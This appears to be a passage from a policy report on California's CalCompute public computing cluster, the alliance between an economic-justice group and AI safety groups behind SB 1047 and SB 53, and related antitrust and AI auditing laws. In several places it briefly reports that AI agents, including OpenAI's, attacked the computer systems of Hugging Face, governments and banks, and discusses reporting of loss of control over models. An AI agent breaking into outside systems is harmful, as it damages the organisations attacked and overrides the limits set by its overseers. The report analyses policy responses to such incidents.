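The page, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, also gives an idea of the group's resources. The group asks for $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power for experiments and for researchers who lack access to it. The total, $13,700, is about a third of the $40,000 price that Narechania and Sitaraman gave for one Nvidia H100 chip.

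The volunteers set out to cover all seven parts of the statutory report in three stages between September and December. Romo described the result to Fox-Sowell mainly as a map of who in California has computing power, who needs it and how they could share it. A small group can map this well if universities and agencies cooperate. A reliable cost estimate will be harder because it depends on the cluster's size, location and hardware, and no public body has decided any of these.

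Romo hopes to keep the map up to date after January. The statutory consortium could not have done so, because it would have dissolved.

### Labor, ESCAA and the safety groups

Many of the consortium's volunteers are academics. Fox-Sowell reported that it includes researchers from seven California universities, among them the University of Southern California and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. It also includes Empire AI, New York's shared computing initiative for AI research, so the Californians can consult people who have already worked on a similar state program.

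The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* (May 2026 version) names the Berkeley and Riverside campuses as founding institutions and four outside organizations as partners: the Economic Security Project, TechEquity, Encode and Secure AI. No union appears in that list or in Fox-Sowell's account. Individual union members may be involved, but the volunteers have no equivalent of the three labor seats that the Speaker would have filled. Labor's absence matters because two of the report's seven parts concern the workforce, and labor organizations had supported SB 53.

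ESCAA is connected to the work through its parent organization, the Economic Security Project. Kat Phan is the project's California research and policy manager and was part of the team behind ESCAA, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's profile *Kat Phan*. The coalition lists her as an "Advocate & Partner", which shows that the organizations work together but not that she or ESCAA has a seat on the consortium.

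It is also unclear whether ESCAA itself asked for the 2026 appropriation. Its parent was a partner in a coalition that openly sought the money. But CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 4 on State Administration* (2026), a transcript of the April hearing, shows that nobody responded when the vice chair, Roger Niello, invited public comment. This is weak evidence that ESCAA did not ask, since CalCompute was not on the agenda and advocates often lobby legislators in private.

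The partner list shows that the alliance behind SB 53 continued after the bill passed. Encode and the Secure AI Project both let the coalition name them as partners even though the safety rules had already become law. Deeksha Vaidyanathan, a Berkeley student in the coalition, had lobbied for SB 53 in a youth group that included Encode, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Deeksha Vaidyanathan*. The list does not show how much work the two safety groups have done for the appropriation.

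### GovOps's proposal for a surcharge

CalCompute returned to the state's agenda in the autumn of 2026, this time as part of a debate about safety. After AI agents attacked the computer systems of governments, banks and other companies, Newsom requested recommendations on the state's AI safety laws in a September executive order. GovOps published them in a paper on 16 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation.

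GovOps called for CalCompute to be publicly owned and operated, Fox-Sowell reported. Independent researchers could use it to test advanced AI systems, check whether safety measures work and look for security weaknesses. Funding would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, which California will certify to assess AI models under SB 813.

This plan connects the two halves of the alliance's program more closely than SB 53 did. Developers' payments for safety checks would fund a public cluster, which researchers would use for more safety checks. The plan also gives a practical account of how public computing could help prevent a catastrophe, which ESCAA's statements lacked.

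But it changes the main reason for building the cluster. CalMatters noted that the GovOps paper deals only with catastrophic risk, not with protections against other harms such as discrimination and job loss. Romo supports the recommendations but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of a larger need for people to have some control over private AI companies. The two purposes could also compete for computing time, because startups and community organizations could not use the hours that safety researchers spend testing models on CalCompute.

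There is good evidence that outside testers need more independence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, provided by OpenAI. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them.

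CalCompute could solve only part of this problem. Researchers would still need a developer's permission, and perhaps its free credits, to test a closed model. The cluster would be more useful for testing open models and for experiments that researchers design themselves.

### How much a surcharge could raise

The METR investigation gives a rough sense of scale, although the credits were a donation, not a fee. If a verification organization charged $400,000 for an assessment and the state added a 10% surcharge, the state would receive $40,000, enough for one H100. Raising $21 million a year at that rate would require $210 million in annual fees, or 525 such assessments.

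Fees may be much higher, especially if developers have to pay for checks throughout training and after release. CalMatters reported that the recommendations would make independent testing mandatory. The surcharge depends heavily on that change, because an extra charge would give developers another reason not to hire a verification organization if hiring one were optional.

The money might also arrive slowly. SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to certify verification organizations, though Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster. Unless the state adopts the surcharge and certifies the organizations well before that date, legislators will need another way to fund planning in 2027.

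A surcharge does have one advantage over the private donations that SB 53 allows the University of California to accept for the cluster. Because the charge is compulsory, developers could not threaten to withhold it, as donors can, if researchers publish embarrassing results.

### Governor-elect Becerra and the new Legislature

Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, according to CalMatters. His support is the clearest sign that the next administration might pay for it. In his response to the GovOps paper, however, he singled out incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models as measures he wanted to enact quickly.

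Newsom's announcement, as published by Random Lengths News, describes independent testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on using AI to design new AI models, but does not mention CalCompute. CalCompute could easily drop out of a future bill if supporters treat the other recommendations as more urgent.

No bill in the new session could have taken up the surcharge before 7 December 2026, when legislators could first propose new bills. CalCompute will also need a new champion in Sacramento, because Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress.

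California's colleges may compete with CalCompute for state money. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the community college system is asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar, and California State University has held early talks with both systems about working together. If the University of California builds its own network first, CalCompute could become an extension of it, or legislators could decide they no longer need a separate cluster.

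### Cost and scale

SB 53 leaves the cost estimate for CalCompute to the consortium, so the table uses the H100 price of $40,000 to compare several possible or existing amounts of computing power. The calculation for the community colleges assumes, unrealistically, that they would spend their whole request on chips. The 10,000-chip cluster is an invented example.

| Example | AI chips | Cost at $40,000 a chip |
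|---|---|---|
| Community colleges' request | 525 | $21 million |
| National Research Platform | 1,465 | $58.6 million |
| Invented state cluster | 10,000 | $400 million |
| Meta's planned supply, reported in 2024 | 350,000 | $14 billion |

The National Research Platform is an academic network whose members share their computing power. According to Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*, its 82 member institutions contribute 126 data centers. Its chips vary, so replacing them might cost more or less than the figure in the table. The other figures are also rough, because they leave out buildings, electricity and staff.

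Meta's planned supply of chips was about 240 times as large as the research platform's. Buying that many would have cost California $14 billion, or about 5.5% of its $253 billion in General Fund spending for 2026–27, and no legislature is likely to approve that.

A cluster of 10,000 chips would have cost $400 million, or about 0.16% of the same $253 billion in spending. It would make a large difference to academics, with almost seven times as many chips as the research platform, but it would have only one chip for every 35 in Meta's plan.

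The UC CalCompute Coalition says that training a leading model can cost $80 million to $100 million, and the newest models probably cost more. The community colleges' $21 million would cover about a quarter of the lower figure.

### What a state cluster could achieve

The coalition makes the same basic case as ESCAA. In support, it says that Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to computing power and that Amazon did the same for Anthropic. A public cluster would give some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rivals an alternative.

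It could not do so for many of them. A cluster of a few thousand chips would fill up long before it took a noticeable amount of business from Amazon, so the effect on competition would probably be as marginal as Narechania and Sitaraman expected. The coalition's profile of Phan nevertheless says that SB 53 provides "free and low-cost access" for startups, researchers and public institutions. The statute does not guarantee any of them free or cheap access, and directs the consortium to recommend who should be allowed to use the cluster.

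The volunteers' argument about sensitive data is stronger. Their Manifund page says that small institutions handling medical or student records could work under publicly set terms instead of negotiating expensive contracts with private companies. This would need a far smaller cluster than Meta's, so California could try it at a modest cost.

Some of the UC CalCompute Coalition's other arguments are weaker than it claims. In a summary of its essays, the coalition cites 26 months of failures at commercial cloud companies as a reason to build public infrastructure. But a public cluster can fail too, and it would protect a state agency only if the agency had prepared to move its work there. A backup on two private clouds might serve the same purpose.

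The UC CalCompute Coalition also wants California to depend less on companies caught up in national politics. Its *When Washington Proved Why CalCompute Must Exist* uses a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to argue that a few private owners should not control the most powerful AI systems. Owning a cluster would give the state control over the machines but not over Anthropic's models, so California would still need to run open models or train its own.

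For now, the state is buying more from private AI companies. In June 2026 Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies access to Anthropic's Claude at half price. The University of California announced an agreement in November to provide students with ChatGPT. These deals give people a finished product immediately. CalCompute would offer computing power that many agencies and students would not know how to use without help, which makes the statute's requirement for training staff more important than it may look.

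A skeptic could also object that California already has public computing power. The San Diego Supercomputer Center helps lead the National Research Platform, and the state has a new regional center for food and agriculture (Haley 2026, *Supercomputer Center launches at Fresno State*). The Legislative Analyst's Office cited duplication in arguing against the college teaching grants, and it could do the same with CalCompute.

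Romo's map could help answer that objection by showing where machines sit idle and which researchers lack access to them. Sharing existing machines might help those researchers sooner and more cheaply than building a new cluster. But ESCAA wanted CalCompute mainly to weaken the hold of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on cloud computing, and sharing machines would do little to achieve that.

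## Bills that had only one of the two partners

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) also sponsored two antitrust bills in 2025 and 2026 without a safety group as a partner. In the same period, legislators in California and New York passed three AI bills with no known economic-justice sponsor. All five became law, so they give a rough idea of what each side could achieve without the other.

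### AB 325 and algorithmic price fixing

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both SB 53 and AB 325, the price-fixing bill that Olle supported in Sacramento in April 2025. AB 325's author, Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, wanted to update the Cartwright Act, the 1907 law that bans California companies from agreeing to fix prices.

Competitors can now coordinate prices without talking to each other. For example, several landlords might give their data to the same software company and then charge the rents it recommends. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) warned that this kind of price fixing is more efficient than the old kind and even harder to detect and prove.

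The California Legislature's *AB 325* prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a price-fixing conspiracy. It prohibits coercing another business into adopting an algorithm's recommended price for similar products. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but does not have to rule out that the companies acted independently.

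The first prohibition adds the least, because conspiring to fix prices was already illegal whatever tools the companies used. The rule on complaints may matter most in practice, because plaintiffs rarely have access to records showing how the software set prices before a case is under way.

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) names three sponsors: ESCAA, the American Economic Liberties Project and TechEquity Action. CalMatters' *Limit algorithms that set dynamic pricing* lists Attorney General Rob Bonta, prominent unions and the Consumer Federation of California among the supporters, and landlord and hospital groups among the opponents. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) also mentions antipoverty and small-business groups. None of these accounts includes a safety group, though the lists of supporters are only summaries.

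The Assembly passed AB 325 by 54 votes to 17 in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reported that Aguiar-Curry narrowed the bill before the final vote in September to avoid affecting ordinary business practices. Newsom signed it in the same season as SB 53, and both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

### The COMPETE Act

AB 325 left a larger gap in the Cartwright Act, which covered only companies acting together. A single dominant company could use its power to block competitors without breaking that law. Aguiar-Curry's COMPETE Act (AB 1776), introduced in March 2026, prohibits one company from monopolizing or trying to monopolize a market. It also covers monopsony, in which a dominant buyer, such as the only large employer in a town, can hold down what it pays.

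A company may still become dominant by offering a better product, but the law applies if the company gains or keeps its position by unfair means. Courts must weigh whether the conduct promotes or suppresses competition. The American Economic Liberties Project gives the example of Live Nation, which bundles its concert venues with its ticketing business. Independently owned companies based in California are exempt if they have no more than 100 employees and no more than $10 million in average annual receipts.

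The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2026) lists 13 sponsors, including ESCAA (as "Economic Security Action"), TechEquity Action and organizations representing nurses, screenwriters, grocery workers and Teamsters. ESCAA therefore had its usual allies as co-sponsors, which it had lacked on the AI bills. No AI safety group appears among the sponsors or the more than 40 other supporters listed in June 2026.

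More than 100 business groups opposed the bill. Four of them had also objected to SB 53: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Their main complaint was that an early version also banned any single company from "unreasonably" restraining trade, a phrase that no court had defined for a company acting alone. They said it could cast doubt on loyalty programs, rebates and price cuts. Committee staff agreed that the phrase would likely be destabilizing, and the committee chair asked Aguiar-Curry to remove it.

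He also asked her to remove private parties' right to sue under the new rule. The Senate Appropriations Committee made that change on 13 August (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026, *Proposed Broad California Antitrust Legislation Moves Toward Full Senate Vote*). Only the Attorney General and district attorneys can now enforce the rule.

The concession seems to have helped. The Assembly first passed the bill 44 to 17, with only three more yes votes than it needed. Wolffe (2026), in *California to get more power to sue big businesses under anti-monopoly bill*, reported that the final version passed the Assembly 55 to 15 and the Senate 30 to 9. Only two fewer Assembly members voted no, so most of the additional support came from members who had not voted the first time. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

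### A dispute over private lawsuits

The amendments divided the bill's sponsors. The American Economic Liberties Project said in *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026) that it had withdrawn its support after nearly four years of work on the proposal. It argued that private plaintiffs bring around 90% of federal antitrust cases, while the federal government went almost 25 years without a major monopolization case before it sued Google in 2020. The group also said that prosecutors, who have limited budgets, could not recover damages for the small businesses that monopolies harm.

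It also objected to a clause that stops people from using California's Unfair Competition Law to bring the same claims indirectly. National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026) describes the clause as applying to violations of the new rule. Older claims would survive under that reading, but the American Economic Liberties Project expected companies to argue for a broader one in court.

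Economic Security California Action welcomed the same bill in *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026). In it, Olle said the Chamber of Commerce had wrongly bet that "stripping one enforcement mechanism" would kill the bill. She called the result California's strongest tools against monopoly abuse in more than a century.

Both groups could be right, since a rule that only prosecutors can enforce is weaker than its supporters wanted but stronger than no rule. AB 325 gives some support to the case for private lawsuits. Industry had warned that the law would lead to many frivolous suits, but by September 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project knew of only one suit under it, in which consumers accused a network of gas stations of coordinating prices through software. Eight months is too short to rule out many more, but without the right to sue, there might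 have been no enforcement.

ESCAA accepted the COMPETE Act much as it had kept campaigning for SB 1047 in 2024 after that bill lost its pricing duty. Its partnership with safety groups alone therefore does not explain its willingness to compromise on SB 53.

### What the COMPETE Act could do about AI

The COMPETE Act covers some of the conduct that ESCAA wanted SB 1047 to prevent. Economic Security Project's *The COMPETE Act Would Hold Big Tech Accountable for Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026) argued that the bill would make it harder for dominant technology platforms to favor their own products or use their position as gatekeepers against smaller companies. A cloud company that gave worse terms to AI startups competing with its own models might face a case under the act.

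SB 1047's pricing duty would have applied in advance to every operator of a large computing cluster, whether or not the company dominated its market. Under the COMPETE Act, prosecutors must prove after the fact that a company had "substantial market power", a term the law does not define. In a cloud computing case, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company on trial had such power itself, not just that the three largest companies had it together.

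The law may still avoid one of the obstacles Narechania and Sitaraman described in federal antitrust law, because it requires California courts to treat federal rulings as "at most instructive". Judiciary Committee staff named a 2004 Supreme Court decision about Verizon's treatment of competing phone companies as one that California courts should probably not follow. A startup in a similar dispute with its cloud supplier could benefit if prosecutors took up its case.

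After two AI bills that combined safety with economic policy, Wiener put competition rules in a separate bill, SB 1074. It would stop online platforms owned by companies worth at least $1 trillion from favoring their own products. The bill was still before a Senate committee in June 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In New York, as in Congress, a bill's sponsors are legislators, so the list of sponsors does not show which outside groups helped write it. No economic-justice group is known to have played the role in New York that ESCAA played in California.

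The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with text based on SB 53. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026.

The agreed amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and its requirement for a transparency report with each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law.

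New York kept several rules that are stricter than California's, including its 72-hour deadline for most incident reports. Developers must also describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and charge them to cover its costs. California has no equivalent office, and the surcharge GovOps proposed for CalCompute would pay for computing power.

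New York's RAISE Act contains no public computing plan and no competition rules. It exempts universities doing academic research and Empire AI, the state's public computing project. New York therefore has both a public computing project and a frontier AI law without having combined them in one bill. This weakens the case that California needed to combine the two, although New York's legislators could copy much of their safety law from SB 53, which the combined alliance had already helped to pass.

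### SB 813 and AB 1405

California took up outside testing of AI again in 2026, after SB 53 lost its audit requirement the year before. Two new bills created a system for judging the people who check AI.

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a plan to protect developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by their models if a private body had certified them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A January 2026 version would have created a state AI standards commission. The final law instead has GovOps certify verification organizations, which will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

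Senator Jerry McNerney's office (2026) called the system "voluntary", so a developer worried about what an assessment might find could decline to have one.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names a single sponsor, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Fathom did not sponsor SB 1047 or SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that various AI safety organizations supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it. McNerney's summary of the bill does not mention a public computing cluster or competition rules.

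Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent. It is unclear whether an outside group sponsored the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software-industry group, opposed it in August 2025, and the bill then waited in the Senate Appropriations Committee. In June 2026 Bauer-Kahan and McNerney announced that they would revise their bills so that the two would work together. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

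Concern about corporate power was part of this campaign too. Bauer-Kahan said the two bills would protect communities from "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies". The year before, she had introduced AB 1345, an earlier attempt to ban monopolization by a single company, but it died in committee. The Omidyar Network (2026), which had supported SB 53, backed both auditing bills and the COMPETE Act. Some legislators and funders worked on both subjects even when the bills' sponsors did not.

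### Comparing the bills

None of the three AI bills in this comparison includes a public computing plan or competition rules, and neither antitrust bill deals with catastrophic risk. ESCAA's clearest contribution to the joint bills was therefore probably CalCompute. The safety rules could evidently pass without it, and ESCAA could get antitrust laws passed without help from the safety groups.

The votes also suggest that CalCompute did not make SB 53 as divisive as ESCAA's antitrust bills. In the Assembly, about 24% of the votes cast on AB 325 were against it, as were about 21% in the final vote on the COMPETE Act, compared with about 13% for SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a final Assembly vote of 67 to 6 on SB 813, or about 8% against. A public cluster imposes no duties on existing businesses, which may explain why it attracted less opposition than rules about how they compete.

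Five bills are too few to separate the sponsors' effect from other factors. Choosing only bills that became law also makes passage look easier than it was. AB 1345 died, and another bill on pricing algorithms, SB 295, failed in an Assembly floor vote. The New York law is not an independent test, because its final version borrowed from SB 53.

The bills also reached governors in different circumstances. Newsom's expert group had recommended outside evaluation before he received SB 813, and legislators passed the bill weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The comparison does not show whether he would have signed SB 53 without CalCompute.

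| Bill | Outside sponsors | Economic provisions | AI safety provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 325 (California) | ESCAA, American Economic Liberties Project, TechEquity Action | Ban on price fixing through shared algorithms | None | Signed in 2025 |
| COMPETE Act (California) | 13 groups, including ESCAA, TechEquity Action and unions; one later withdrew support | Ban on monopolization by a single company | None | Signed in September 2026, without private lawsuits |
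| RAISE Act (New York) | No formal role for outside groups | None | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |
| SB 813 (California) | Fathom | None | State certification of independent verification organizations | Signed in September 2026 |
| AB 1405 (California) | None identified | None | Register and standards for AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |

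## What each side gained and gave up

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) and the safety groups worked together on two bills, but each side cared most about a different part of them. Support lists, press releases and interviews show some of what each side gained. In the table, a claim is "documented" if official records or the organizations' own publications establish it, "stated" if it depends on a participant's word, and "inferred" if it fits the evidence but nobody has confirmed it.

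| Possible gain or cost | Side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and progressive endorsements | Safety groups | Endorsements documented, ESCAA's role inferred |
| Experience in Sacramento | Safety groups | Experience documented, its effect inferred |
| A pro-innovation selling point | Safety groups | Documented |
| An uncontroversial start for SB 53 | Safety groups | Stated by Wiener |
| An answer to the charge of serving wealthy donors | Safety groups | Inferred |
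| A spending item for opponents to attack | Safety groups (cost) | No good evidence |
| CalCompute in statute | ESCAA | Documented |
| A place in AI policy and publicity for anti-monopoly ideas | ESCAA | Documented |
| Money from AI safety donors | ESCAA | No known grant |
| Support for a weaker law and an unfunded cluster | ESCAA (cost) | Documented |

### Endorsements and experience in Sacramento

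The support lists contain little evidence that ESCAA brought its allies in organized labor to the safety groups' side, though it could have. One labor organization supported SB 1047 at the start. In August 2024 Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation supported the bill. He didn't say who had recruited them.

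Encode seems to deserve the credit for Hollywood's support of SB 1047. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who criticized the bill, wrote that Encode had recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which quotes Ball, suggests that the union also had its own reasons to support the bill, such as fear of AI copying actors' voices.

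In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of SB 53's supporters that named the co-sponsors and 51 others. Three of the 51 are labor organizations: the state labor federation, the service employees' state council and a district council of the Iron Workers. At least ten work with children, parents or young people, which is closer to Encode's field than to ESCAA's.

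TechEquity Action is on the list, but the nurses', screenwriters' and grocery workers' unions that worked with ESCAA on antitrust law are not. Some of these unions may have left the matter to the labor federation. ESCAA may also have persuaded supporters in private, but there is no published account of it doing so.

ESCAA's experience is easier to establish. Besides her years in issue advocacy, Olle had been board president of Emerge California, which trains Democratic women to run for office, and had helped found a political action committee for parents, according to the podcast page *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*. The safety groups were newer to state politics. The Astral Codex Ten post, by a supporter of SB 1047, says the bill's opponents had been building political influence for decades, longer than his own side had existed.

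The effect of this experience is harder to judge. Committee analyses quote the sponsors' letters but not their testimony, so they don't show who persuaded which legislator. Calvin said Wiener himself was "very deeply in the details," which suggests the bill depended less on its sponsors' skill than many sponsored bills do.

### A benefit to set beside the duties

CalCompute gave supporters something to offer besides new obligations. The SB 1047 campaign's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* listed CalCompute under the heading "Supports AI competition and innovation," along with the pricing duty and an advisory council on open-source AI. When the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, Economic Security California Action devoted the subheading of its press release to CalCompute.

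This selling point did not save SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, writing that it might restrict innovation. Some of the bill's natural supporters may hardly have noticed CalCompute. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast summarized the provisions she considered most important, which covered safety plans, audits, liability and whistleblowers. CalCompute was presumably among what she called "a few other bits and pieces".

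CalCompute was more useful to the safety groups the following year. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Wiener said he had started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the CalCompute public cloud and the whistleblower protections, and planned to consider additions once the governor's experts had reported (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). The safety groups therefore had a bill moving through the Legislature before they knew what the experts would recommend. The whistleblower protections alone might have served this purpose, but unlike CalCompute, they imposed duties on AI companies.

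### The charge of serving wealthy technology donors

Some opponents described SB 1047 as an attempt by the largest AI companies to write rules that would keep out competitors. The safety groups also had ties to the industry. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* notes that Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was also safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company.

ESCAA seemed well placed to answer this charge because it campaigned against monopolies and could turn the accusation back on the bill's opponents. In June 2024, Economic Security Project Action published Olle's complaint that "Big Tech companies and their wealthy investors" were the ones fighting the bill.

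The bill's other defenders answered critics differently. The Astral Codex Ten author pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, and that Hendrycks had given up his shares in an AI safety company. Kevin Frazier, a *Scaling Laws* host, told Wiener that critics had accused his side of secrecy and of hearing from only one camp in the safety debate. Wiener replied that he had sent his 2023 outline to investors and senior technology figures, including some he expected to dislike it, and had heard little back. He did not mention that one of his co-sponsors was an economic-justice group.

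### What ESCAA gained

ESCAA's firmest gain is that the CalCompute cluster is in state law. But the law's stated purposes for it do not include ESCAA's own aim, more competition in cloud computing. Wiener described CalCompute to the Assembly privacy committee as a cluster for research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee came closer to ESCAA's view when it wrote, in its analysis of the early bill, that CalCompute would "counter the imbalance in access to AI infrastructure".

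This difference could matter if the state ever designs the cluster. A small facility for academic safety research would satisfy much of the statutory language but do almost nothing to reduce the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. ESCAA would have to argue again for a larger one.

The group also gained a recognized place in AI policy. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action listed itself immediately after Wiener among the leaders of the campaign for AI safety in California. Its co-sponsorship of both bills makes that self-description reasonable.

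Its position is less visible to outsiders. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reviewed both bills after AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. It quoted Wiener but named no co-sponsor. The order it described covered emergency shutdowns, outside evaluators and incident reports, all of which belong to the safety groups' half of the program.

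Still, the bills let ESCAA make its case against concentrated power to people who were following AI safety. On the day of the signing, the Economic Security Project named the three dominant cloud companies in its release about the safety law. A 2024 podcast interview with Olle introduced CalCompute as a "lesser known part" of SB 1047, so ESCAA's case probably reached fewer people than the argument over the safety rules did.

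### Money from AI safety donors

There is no known grant from an AI safety donor to ESCAA or to either of its national organizations, the Economic Security Project and Economic Security Project Action. Such a grant would be a simple explanation for ESCAA's interest in catastrophic risk.

The safety groups' funding is partly public. The Future of Life Institute gave Encode a grant for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and major donor to AI safety. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but this does not prove that the group received a grant.

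The known grants to ESCAA's side come from large general foundations. Ford Foundation's *Economic Security Project, Inc* records a $1 million grant approved in November 2023. Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* describes support for a free tax filing campaign and for work against cuts in public spending. Both subjects fit ESCAA's program before it took up AI.

Economic Security Project Action's revenue rose by 85% in 2024, from about $2.5 million to $4.6 million, and its spending more than doubled, according to Siviq, a website that summarizes nonprofits' tax filings. The figures do not show who gave the money or whether the increase was related to SB 1047, the bill the group co-sponsored that year. 2024 was also a presidential election year, when many advocacy groups raise and spend more.

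The lack of a known grant is weak evidence that none exists, because federal law lets organizations of this type keep their donors' names out of public filings. Public information is incomplete even for the Economic Security Project, a charity with $14.6 million in revenue in 2024 according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*. Grantable's *Economic Security Project Inc* lists $30.9 million from 46 funders between 2020 and 2024, but its public summary does not name the three largest.

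ESCAA wanted CalCompute, which is enough to explain its choice without a hidden donor. AI safety money for a group like ESCAA would also be plausible, though. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $3.6 million in recommendations for applications aimed only at "fairness".

### The price ESCAA paid

ESCAA co-sponsored a law much weaker than the bill it had first supported. In September 2025, Assembly committee staff called SB 53 "very light-touch" and its penalties "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. ESCAA's statements on the signing did not mention any concession.

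The compromise fits poorly with ESCAA's own reasoning. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law and SB 53 is a transparency law. He said a company with no safety policy would have to admit this publicly, and he expected the reaction to deter most companies from going without one. But ESCAA had argued that a few companies dominate AI. If that is right, customers who dislike a developer's policy have few alternatives, so public embarrassment will work less well than in a competitive market.

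A cut to the reporting rules mattered within a year. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version that would have required developers to report a loss of control of a model if it damaged property. The final law requires a report of a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. After the hacking incidents of 2026, CalMatters reported that the law "sets a high bar" and that advocates wanted to lower it to cover more such incidents. Developers might have had to report some of those attacks under the July version.

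The July version would also have required developers to reveal how much time outside testers had with a model before release, whether the testers were independent and what they were not allowed to disclose. The final law requires large developers to report only the extent of outside testers' involvement. A company could name a respected tester without saying that the tester had only a few days to do the work.

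ESCAA also risked its credibility over CalCompute. Olle said on the day of the signing that California now had "an investment in the computing power" for AI that serves the public. The law provided no money, and legislators who believed the claim might have seen less need for an appropriation.

### The price the safety groups paid

There is little evidence that CalCompute made the bills easier to attack. Wiener counted it among the least controversial parts of SB 1047, and the opposition letters that Assembly staff quoted on SB 53 did not criticize it.

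The state's budget problems hurt SB 1047's safety provisions more than CalCompute. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that saving money was one reason for the August 2024 amendments, which removed the planned Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had doubted that California could find enough money and technical staff for a new regulator. CalCompute stayed in the bill because it would have cost nothing until legislators voted to fund it.

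The safety groups gave up a great deal between the two bills. SB 1047 was already a compromise for them. Calvin said many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licenses for developers, strict liability (responsibility for harm even when the developer wasn't careless) or government testing of models. But he and Wiener described the changes to the safety rules as responses to companies, open-source developers or the governor. Neither suggested that the safety groups had traded away a safety requirement to keep CalCompute.

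After the veto, Ball warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause" if its supporters formed what he called an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He thought this would alienate technology optimists who might otherwise help. He recommended breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

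The Astral Codex Ten post replied that coalitions don't require full agreement. It also expressed doubt that smaller bills would win over the industry, since companies had kept fighting SB 1047 after Wiener weakened it.

SB 53 partly vindicated both men. It was the kind of narrower bill Ball had recommended, and it won Anthropic's support and passed the Legislature easily. But the safety groups achieved this without leaving ESCAA, and unions supported the bill too, so an alliance with the left proved compatible with a moderate bill.

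### Shared belief or an exchange of support

One way to understand such an alliance is as logrolling, or vote trading, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A legislator who cares a lot about a dam and little about a school votes for a colleague's school in return for a vote for the dam. Putting both projects in one bill makes the trade safer, because neither legislator can secure their own project and then vote against the other's.

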